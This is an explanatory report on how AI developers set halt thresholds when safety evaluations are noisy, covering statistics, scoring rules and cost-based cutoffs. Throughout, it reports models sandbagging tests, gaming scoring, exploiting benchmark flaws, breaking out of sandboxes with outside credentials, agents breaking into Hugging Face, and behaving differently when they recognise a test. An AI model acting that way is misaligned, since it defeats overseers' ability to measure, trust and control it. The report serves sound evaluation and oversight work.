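# Setting halt thresholds for AI development when safety evaluations are noisy

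## What a halt threshold is and how it works

A halt threshold is a limit that an AI developer sets in advance. If a safety evaluation result crosses it, the developer stops or restricts some of its work. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let others continue.

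In this report, a halt is any stop or restriction that a developer places on training, internal use or release for safety reasons, however long it lasts. Halt thresholds depend on measurements of AI models, and these are uncertain, so any threshold will sometimes stop safe work and sometimes let dangerous work continue. In early August, OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra was over the threshold.

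### From evaluation to restart

The written rule behind the Astra decision is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development, and until OpenAI has specified what would meet that standard, it must "halt further development".

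The chain starts with an evaluation, a set of tasks that testers give the model under controlled conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing Astra with automated benchmarks and expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. One benchmark contained 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The testers chose recently disclosed flaws because older ones might have been in Astra's training data.

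Such a test yields a score, such as the share of flaws for which the model built a working attack. The Critical threshold, however, is defined in words. A model reaches it if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". No benchmark measures "many" or "hardened", so someone has to decide which score counts as a sign of that ability. A careful developer will set the halt threshold below the score at which the model becomes dangerous, and the difference between the two is the safety margin. For example, using invented numbers, if a model becomes dangerous once it can exploit 16 of the 20 flaws, the developer might set the halt threshold at 12.

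At a review point, which may come before a release, at regular intervals or partway through training, the developer compares the result with the threshold. When the result is unclear, the decision depends on whether the developer halts only if the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or halts unless the evidence shows that it has not. OpenAI's August decision followed the second, stricter rule. But an unclear result does not always lead to a halt. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

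People then decide what to do, since a crossed threshold does not stop anything by itself. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a more automatic rule for single activities. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Those 30 minutes are a short grace period, which is a limited time for finding the cause of a bad result before the final decision.

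The halt itself can be narrow or wide:

- **One activity.** After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.
- **A training run.** In August OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while smaller runs continued.
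- **Internal use.** Employees often work with a model before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a stage of its own, between research and release, with a safety review before a model may advance.
- **Release.** The developer keeps a finished model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Halting only the release of a model still leaves a risk, because a model with strong hacking skills can do damage from inside the developer's network without any outside user.

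The last component is the restart condition, the evidence that the developer requires before work resumes. Because waiting does not make a model less capable, a halt triggered by a capability result usually needs a restart condition based on something else, such as better safeguards or tighter security, as in the Preparedness Framework. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that the bar for resuming might be higher than the bar for stopping, so that the model has to pass a more demanding and more varied set of tests than the ones it failed. This makes statistical sense because one lucky rerun could end the halt if the developer used the same test and threshold for both decisions.

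### Whether a model can, and whether it will

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, distinguished two kinds of evaluation in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task, such as copying itself to another computer, if it were trying to. A safety evaluation, which many developers call an alignment evaluation, tests under what circumstances the model would try.

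Hubinger considered capability evaluations trustworthy if testers do them carefully and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task being tested. If the model still fails after this training, that is decent evidence that it cannot do the task. A known weakness of the method is sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. The Preparedness Framework tells evaluators either to find a way to bring out the model's full ability or to assume a cautious upper bound on it.

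Hubinger saw no robust method for safety evaluations. Part of the difficulty is that testers can only sample the circumstances a model might meet, and showing that it will not misbehave would require covering all of them. Showing that a model can write exploits, by contrast, takes only one working exploit. The model may also notice that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

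OpenAI's tests of Astra include both kinds. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit writing. To find out how it would behave, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests from the hardest tasks in the cyber evaluation during which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bait was the surrounding security infrastructure. In the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the bait 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a real difference under the same conditions, but it is weaker evidence than the benchmark score because Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation.

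As long as a model is too weak to do serious harm, capability evaluations alone can justify continuing development. Once it crosses a capability threshold, the justification has to rest on safeguards and on the model's own conduct, which is what testers measure worst. A developer may therefore halt on fairly solid evidence and restart on weaker evidence. Hubinger wanted developers to acknowledge this in their policies by leaving the safety test for very powerful models explicitly blank until researchers could examine a model's inner workings well enough to fill it in.

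### Noise, bias and the four outcomes

Evaluation results can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise is random variation that averages out over enough measurements. Bias is an error that pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with more measurement. Suppose a traveller uses a bathroom scale to check her suitcase against an airline's 23-kilogram limit. If the reading varies between 22.6 and 23.3 depending on how the case stands, that is noise, and she can average it out by weighing the case repeatedly. If the scale stands on a thick carpet and reads a kilogram light every time, that is bias, and a hundred weighings won't correct it. She can allow for both by packing until the scale reads 21.5, but then she leaves behind a pair of shoes that she could have taken.

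Running a benchmark repeatedly on an AI model reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct for a model that holds back in tests or for testers who don't find the instructions that bring out its full ability.

Since the result can be wrong, every comparison with a threshold has one of four outcomes:

| | The work was acceptably safe | The work was too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The result crosses the threshold** | False halt | Correct halt |
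| **The result stays below it** | Correct continuation | Missed halt |

The developer knows whether it halted or continued, but has to guess whether that was the right decision, and it often learns little more afterwards. Nothing bad follows either a false halt or a correct one, so the two look the same to the developer. A missed halt can look like a correct decision to continue until something goes wrong.

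For a given test, lowering the threshold reduces missed halts but increases false ones. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also thought it crucial that no dangerous model fall below it. They left open how to balance the two.

### Origins in 2023

The idea of a halt threshold came out of a debate about pausing AI. In 2023, campaigners called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, regardless of test results. Others preferred a conditional pause, which begins only when evaluations find a dangerous level of ability. They argued that researchers would then have stronger models to study during the pause, and that many more people would support a pause tied to a visible danger. An unconditional pause, however, was easier to explain and gave developers less to manipulate. Both kinds of pause raised worries that progress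 would leap forward once the pause ended, and that less careful rivals would catch up in the meantime.

Developers took up the idea of a conditional halt in what are called responsible scaling policies. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested early models for dangerous abilities, described such a policy as a statement of which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. Anthropic published the first. Hubinger, who disclosed that he had helped draft it, argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well write that condition into the policy.

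Some readers of Hubinger's post were not persuaded. One commenter found the existing policies far vaguer than a real commitment, such as a rule that if a model scores above 20 on a named test for deception, the company stops scaling until the model scores below 10 on a second, more conservative test. In this example, the score above 20 is the halt threshold and the score below 10 is the restart condition. Another commenter objected that tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and that a serious policy would state openly that a pause could last for years. Hubinger accepted the point about unforeseen dangers, which was one reason he put his hopes in tests that examine the model's internals. The policies still spread, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

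A halt by one developer does not stop its competitors, and this is the gap that Alaga and Schuett tried to close. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
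4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds protections, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, a contract between developers, a single auditor who tests every developer's models, or law. Alaga and Schuett thought the single auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable. They also cautioned that an agreement among competitors to stop work may break antitrust law, and that where several auditors operate, a developer that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

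No such scheme governed OpenAI's halts in 2026. On 30 November the company called for common limits that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company gave as a reason that its September pause had hurt it competitively.

### Different thresholds for different decisions

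"Threshold" can mean several things, which suit different purposes. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in the autumn of 2024. The table shows how strongly the experts agreed, on average, that each type of threshold should be used for a given decision.

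| Type of threshold | What defines the line | Decisions it should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The amount of computation that went into training | Which models need closer scrutiny (0.68) |
| Capability | What the model can do, together with adequate safeguards | Whether to add safeguards (1.21), release the model (0.79) or pause development (0.50) |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Whether to shut down a released system (1.07) or pause development (0.93) |
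| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | Whether to release (1.22) and where to put capability thresholds (0.56) |

The experts gave only lukewarm support to pausing development when a model reaches a capability threshold, and their answers to that statement were among the most varied in the survey. Agreement rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, and to 1.27 when the model had crossed a red line. The experts seem to have regarded a development halt as a last resort for when safeguards fail, which is roughly how OpenAI's framework treats it too. These figures are only suggestive, because the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good tool and not everyone answered every question.

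The experts' average response was 0.00 on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically bar release, mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk. They had similar doubts about the tests behind capability thresholds. Most agreed that the limits of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21), though private-sector respondents were noticeably less worried about this than the rest.

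## Why safety evaluation results are noisy

The experts who doubted that evaluations can support capability thresholds had several kinds of error to worry about, some much larger than others. A developer that mistakes bias for noise can pay for thousands of extra test runs without getting a more accurate result.

### Too few tasks

An evaluation contains a limited number of tasks, and the developer uses the result to judge how the model would do on the far larger number it could meet in practice. Luck plays a part in which tasks end up in the test and in how each attempt goes. If the model would solve a share p of all such tasks, each task in the test works like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "solved" with probability p. The variance of one toss is p(1 − p). The average of n independent tosses has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error, which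 is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model can solve half of all tasks of some kind, its score on a test of 50 such tasks has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. Roughly 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, which here means between 36% and 64%. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls only to about a third of that, 0.022, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. The range then narrows to between 46% and 54%.

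The error is even larger in the previous section's invented example, in which a model becomes dangerous once it can exploit 16 of 20 flaws and the developer halts at 12. With only 20 tasks, the standard error for a model that would exploit 80% of such flaws is about 9 percentage points, or nearly two flaws. This model has a 1% chance of exploiting fewer than 12 and not triggering the halt. A weaker model that would exploit only half of such flaws has a 25% chance of exploiting 12 or more, which would halt the work.

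The same formula helps in reading published results. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company had tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 21% for the older Mythos 5.1. If each scenario is an independent trial, the standard error on the 3.1% is about 0.4 points. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is therefore well within the noise, but the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1 is too large to be chance.

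Running the same tasks again removes only part of this error. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeated attempts average out that variation, but they don't show how the model would perform on tasks left out of the test.

### Harms that rarely happen

Many safety tests measure how often a model does something it should almost never do, and the measured rate is often zero. In that case the standard error formula gives an error of zero, as if the test had measured the true rate exactly.

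If a model does harm with probability p on each trial, it avoids harm with probability 1 − p. The chance that it avoids harm on all of n independent trials is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how likely red-team evaluations are to miss rare harmful answers. In these evaluations, testers send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful output. If a model answers 0.1% of such prompts harmfully, the chance that it gives no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a well-known test set, is 0.999³¹³, or 73.1%. The same model would give about a thousand harmful answers in a million similar requests. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

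The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model passes with no harmful answer at all.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

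Testers can also calculate how high the harm rate p could be after n trials with no harm. At 95% confidence, they can rule out any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 1 in 100, and after 3,000, below about 1 in 1,000.

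The rule applies to OpenAI's honeypot tests, in which Astra never took the bait. If OpenAI had run 100 trials, a result of zero would rule out only rates above about 3%. That limit would be far below GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 56%, but a model that carries out millions of tasks could still misbehave many times.

The 73.1% is the chance that a model with that particular harm rate passes, not the chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed. How much a pass should reassure the developer also depends on what it believed beforehand and which harm rates it is comparing. Suppose it considers harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result lowers it to about 7%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall short by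 several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, since developers publish few measured ones, but the contrast between common and rare harms holds over a wide range of rates.

Comparing two models takes even more data. If the old model's harm rate is 1% and the new one's is 0.5%, testers need nearly 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another widely used set, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

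All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Benchmarks seldom meet this assumption, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely the answers within a family agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical answers. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 313 prompts then provide about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the chance that a model with a 0.1% harm rate passes rises from 73% to roughly 91%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation, though the direction of the change is certain.

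Human attackers face the same problem. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each building on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over, preferably with a different person.

Results also depend on what testers count as a trial. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a worse answer than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. That number mattered most for release because users receive individual answers.

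### Scoring rules and scarce long tasks

Chance affects how many tasks a model passes, but testers sometimes also disagree about what counts as a pass, and this can change a result much more.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running. Testers give the model software tasks of different lengths, estimate how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and find where it reaches 50%.

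GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. There were three ways to treat those attempts, and they gave three very different results:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
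| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Each choice has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Leaving such attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. Without that data, little constrains the upper end of the estimate, which is why the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

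METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Each used a different scoring rule, and the highest was about 24 times the lowest. More attempts at the same tasks could have narrowed each interval but could not have shown which scoring rule was right. With a hypothetical halt threshold of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two.

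METR still had to judge the danger, so it used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, and it concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable, but making it is different from comparing a score with a cutoff set in advance.

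METR believes that the wording of the instructions influences how often a model cheats, which can change the evaluation result. Kaur describes a similar effect in tests for harmful answers, where a stricter judge that also flags borderline cases produces a higher measured harm rate for the same model. A halt threshold therefore needs a written scoring rule. Kaur recommends that developers publicly register their decision criteria before they decide on release, so that nobody can choose the rule after seeing the result it gives.

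### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. It includes finding good instructions, supplying suitable tools, and fine-tuning the model on the task. Poor elicitation makes the model score below its real ability, which biases a capability test towards missed halts.

A safety test may understate what a model can do because the testers lack time, skill or, where a developer tests its own model, motivation. They may also lack the budget for enough computing power. Bengio and colleagues describe how models do better, especially on complex reasoning, when they can use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering, so a well-funded user may get more from the same model than the test showed. New techniques applied after the test can also make the model more capable than its results suggest, because much of the recent progress in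 AI has come from refining models after their initial training.

Kaur's method can estimate how much evidence is lost when elicitation is weak. Suppose a team of attackers would extract dangerous output from 90% of truly dangerous models and from 10% of acceptable ones. A dangerous model then has a 10% chance of withstanding the team and an acceptable one has a 90% chance, so if the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts that catches a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Now suppose a weaker team would succeed against only 30% of dangerous models, a figure invented for illustration. If it failed, it would report finding nothing, just as the stronger team would, but its failure would cut the odds by less than a quarter.

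To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If the testers can't bring out the ability in that model, their failure with the new model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. It also helps to know how often the attack appears to succeed against a safe model. An attack that produces alarming output from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones provides no evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

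A positive control can lead a developer to overestimate how good its testers are if the reference model shows its ability openly while the new model holds back. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model might sandbag a test of dangerous abilities because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or for a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of release.

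### Faulty tasks and faulty scoring

Some test items have an incorrect answer key, or a scoring program that rejects good solutions or accepts bad ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one task in ten rejects every correct solution. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks will then score 54% on average. If the faulty tasks accept everything instead, the same model will score 64%. The first fault can hide a dangerous ability, and the second can lead developers to halt work on a model that lacks it.

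Models can also exploit these faults. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a programming task with known flaws from the benchmark TerminalBench 4.0. The model exploited the flaws, so anyone looking only at the score would have credited all of it to ability, when part of it came from the weak task.

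Checking the scores by hand can introduce errors. In other tests, peralice at first took the scoring program's reports of cheating for false alarms, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly but materially from those in the code. A reviewer who had "corrected" the scores after reading only the descriptions would have made them less accurate.

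A broader version of this problem occurs when every item works properly but the collection as a whole is unlike real use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the requests. This alone does not make the benchmarks bad tests, because their makers wanted the prompts to resemble attacks, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. But the rule of three sets an upper limit on the rate of harm only for prompts like those in the test. A model could pass 3,000 such prompts and still often do harm in situations the test leaves out.

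### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. Developers therefore need to know how often models recognise tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do. They have measured how often models recognise tests far better than how much this changes their behaviour.

Models often recognize that they are being tested, and this has become more common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that a research lab found Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Anthropic looked for this awareness in Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real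 choice in roughly four out of ten audit transcripts, compared with about a third for earlier models. An AI judge produced these scores, so they have errors of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use, although the more obvious fear is the reverse. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests with the same models in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether models respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It also reports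 that success rates were between 10 and 37 points lower in the test, and that the models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in more than half of the test runs but in fewer than a quarter of the real cases.

A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Models that correctly guessed that they should heed the warnings succeeded about 61% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only about 23% of the time, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then tested experimentally whether these beliefs changed behaviour. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. This experiment is stronger evidence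 than the comparison with real use, because the tests only approximately matched the real cases.

In peralice's tests, the bias was in the opposite direction. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, adding the same sentence barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also be more consistent with OpenAI's finding than it first appears, because the added sentence hinted at what the test was measuring.

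These results make the drop in sandbox breaches from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 harder to interpret. The drop cannot be explained by chance, but some of it might have occurred because the newer model recognised that it was being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testers. In the forum post, cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would remain outside the test.

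METR raised a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found the model's open misconduct somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to report it. If future models showed much less misconduct, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misconduct. These explanations call for opposite decisions, and evaluators cannot tell which is correct from the test alone.

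OpenAI returned to the problem on 3 December in *How we measure alignment* (2026), which describes its use of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. According to Infobae, the company acknowledges that when a model recognises a test, misbehaviour can look rarer or more common than it is. It also warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can contain small inconsistencies that reveal the test. A developer that has measured this bias for one model therefore cannot assume that the figure holds for the next.

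### What more testing can and cannot fix

Adding tasks to an evaluation reduces noise but not bias, which limits the value of extra tests. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. In the example where faulty tasks turn a true 60% into an average of 54%, the bias is 6 points. The total error is about 9.3 points with 50 tasks, 6.4 with 500, and 6.0 with 5,000. The first increase is well worth making, but the second adds ten times as many tasks and reduces the error by only 0.4 points. Past about 70 tasks, the faulty tasks contribute more error than chance does.

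It also matters whether the extra tests repeat old tasks or add new ones:

| Source of error | More attempts at the same tasks | More independent tasks | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on a single attempt | Reduces it | Reduces it | |
| Luck in the choice of tasks | No effect | Reduces it | Tasks that differ more from one another |
| Rare harms that never appear | Little effect if answers repeat | Reduces it, but takes about 3/p trials | Attacks that better separate safe models from dangerous ones |
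| Disputed scoring | No effect | No effect | A scoring rule fixed in advance |
| Weak elicitation | Little effect | Little effect | Fine-tuning and positive controls |
| Faulty tasks | No effect | No effect if new tasks have the same faults | Checking the tasks and the scoring program |
| Recognition of the test | No effect | No effect if new tasks look equally artificial | Comparison with real use |

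Measuring a bias once and subtracting it from later results works only if the bias stays constant. The gap that Hsu and Arnesen found ranged from 10 to 37 points across only six models. Correcting every result by the midpoint of that range would still leave some of those models almost 14 points out, which is about the same as the 95% margin of error on a test with only 50 tasks.

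## Where to set the line when both errors are costly

Testing can't remove every error, so a developer has to decide how many false halts it will accept to avoid missing a necessary one. That number depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and how likely the model is to be dangerous.

### The expected-cost rule

Let F be the harm from a false halt, such as lost time, revenue and research, and let M be the extra harm from a missed halt, when dangerous work continues.

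Suppose the developer has seen the test result and now thinks the model is dangerous with probability p. If it halts, it bears the cost F only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it continues, it bears the cost M only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Halting is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore:

halt when p > F/(F + M)

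The developer should halt once the probability of danger passes F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false halt and M is the harm from a missed one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a missed halt does 20 times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The cutoff also depends on what the halt would interrupt. Pausing a single activity for an afternoon does little harm. If the harm it might prevent is a thousand times greater, a 0.1% chance of danger is enough to justify the pause. So it can make sense for OpenAI's staff to pause an activity when they cannot disprove an alarm within 30 minutes, but to require stronger evidence before abandoning a whole training run.

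To use the rule, the developer has to turn a test score into a probability that the model is dangerous. The numbers in this example are invented. Safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2. In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One model in ten is dangerous, and a missed halt does 20 times as much harm as a false one.

Before the test, the odds of danger are 1 to 9. A score of x is e^(2x − 2) times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones, so after the test the odds are (1/9) × e^(2x − 2). The rule amounts to halting when these odds exceed F/M, which is 1/20 here. Multiplying both sides by 9 gives e^(2x − 2) > 0.45, and taking logarithms gives 2x − 2 > −0.80, so the developer should halt at any score above 0.60.

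With this threshold, the developer halts 27% of the safe models and misses 8% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, there are 247 false halts, 92 correct halts and 8 missed halts. Nearly three-quarters of all halts are false, yet the threshold is in the right place. A developer that looked only at its false halts might wrongly conclude that the threshold was too strict.

### When more noise calls for an earlier halt

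Now suppose the test is noisier, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The table compares keeping the old threshold with recalculating it.

| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2, old threshold | Standard deviation 2, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt above a score of | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Safe models halted | 27% | 38% | 62% |
| Dangerous models missed | 8% | 24% | 10% |
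| Average cost per model, if a false halt costs 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Lowering the threshold to −0.60 brings missed halts back down to 10%, but the developer then halts most safe models. Halting every model without testing would result in a loss of 0.90 per model. The precise test reduces that loss by more than half, and the noisy test by only a sixth.

More noise does not always call for a lower threshold. If d is the gap between the average scores of safe and dangerous models, s the standard deviation, and q the share of models that are dangerous, the best threshold is:

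d/2 + (s²/d) × ln[(1 − q)F / (qM)]

The term d/2 is the midpoint between the two averages. The rest of the formula shifts the threshold away from that midpoint by an amount that grows with the square of the noise. The direction of the shift depends on what the developer would do without a test. In the example, the average loss per model without a test would be 0.1 × 20 = 2 from continuing and 0.9 from halting, so halting is the better default. A noisier test provides weaker grounds for departing from that default, so the threshold falls as the noise increases.

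If only 1% of models were dangerous, a developer with no test would do better to continue, with an expected loss of 0.2, than to halt, with an expected loss of 0.99. The best threshold would then be 1.80 with the precise test and 4.20 with the noisy one. With the noisy test, the developer would halt only 2% of safe models but miss 86% of dangerous ones. A noisier test therefore justifies more caution only when dangerous models are common enough, or harmful enough, that the developer would halt without a test.

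The formula assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. If some dangerous models hide their ability and score exactly like safe ones, no threshold can separate them.

### What a safety margin has to cover

In the example, the safety margin is the distance from the threshold up to 2, the average score of a dangerous model. The margin is 1.4 with the precise test and 2.6 with the noisy one. This calculation covers only noise, and a real margin has to cover more than that.

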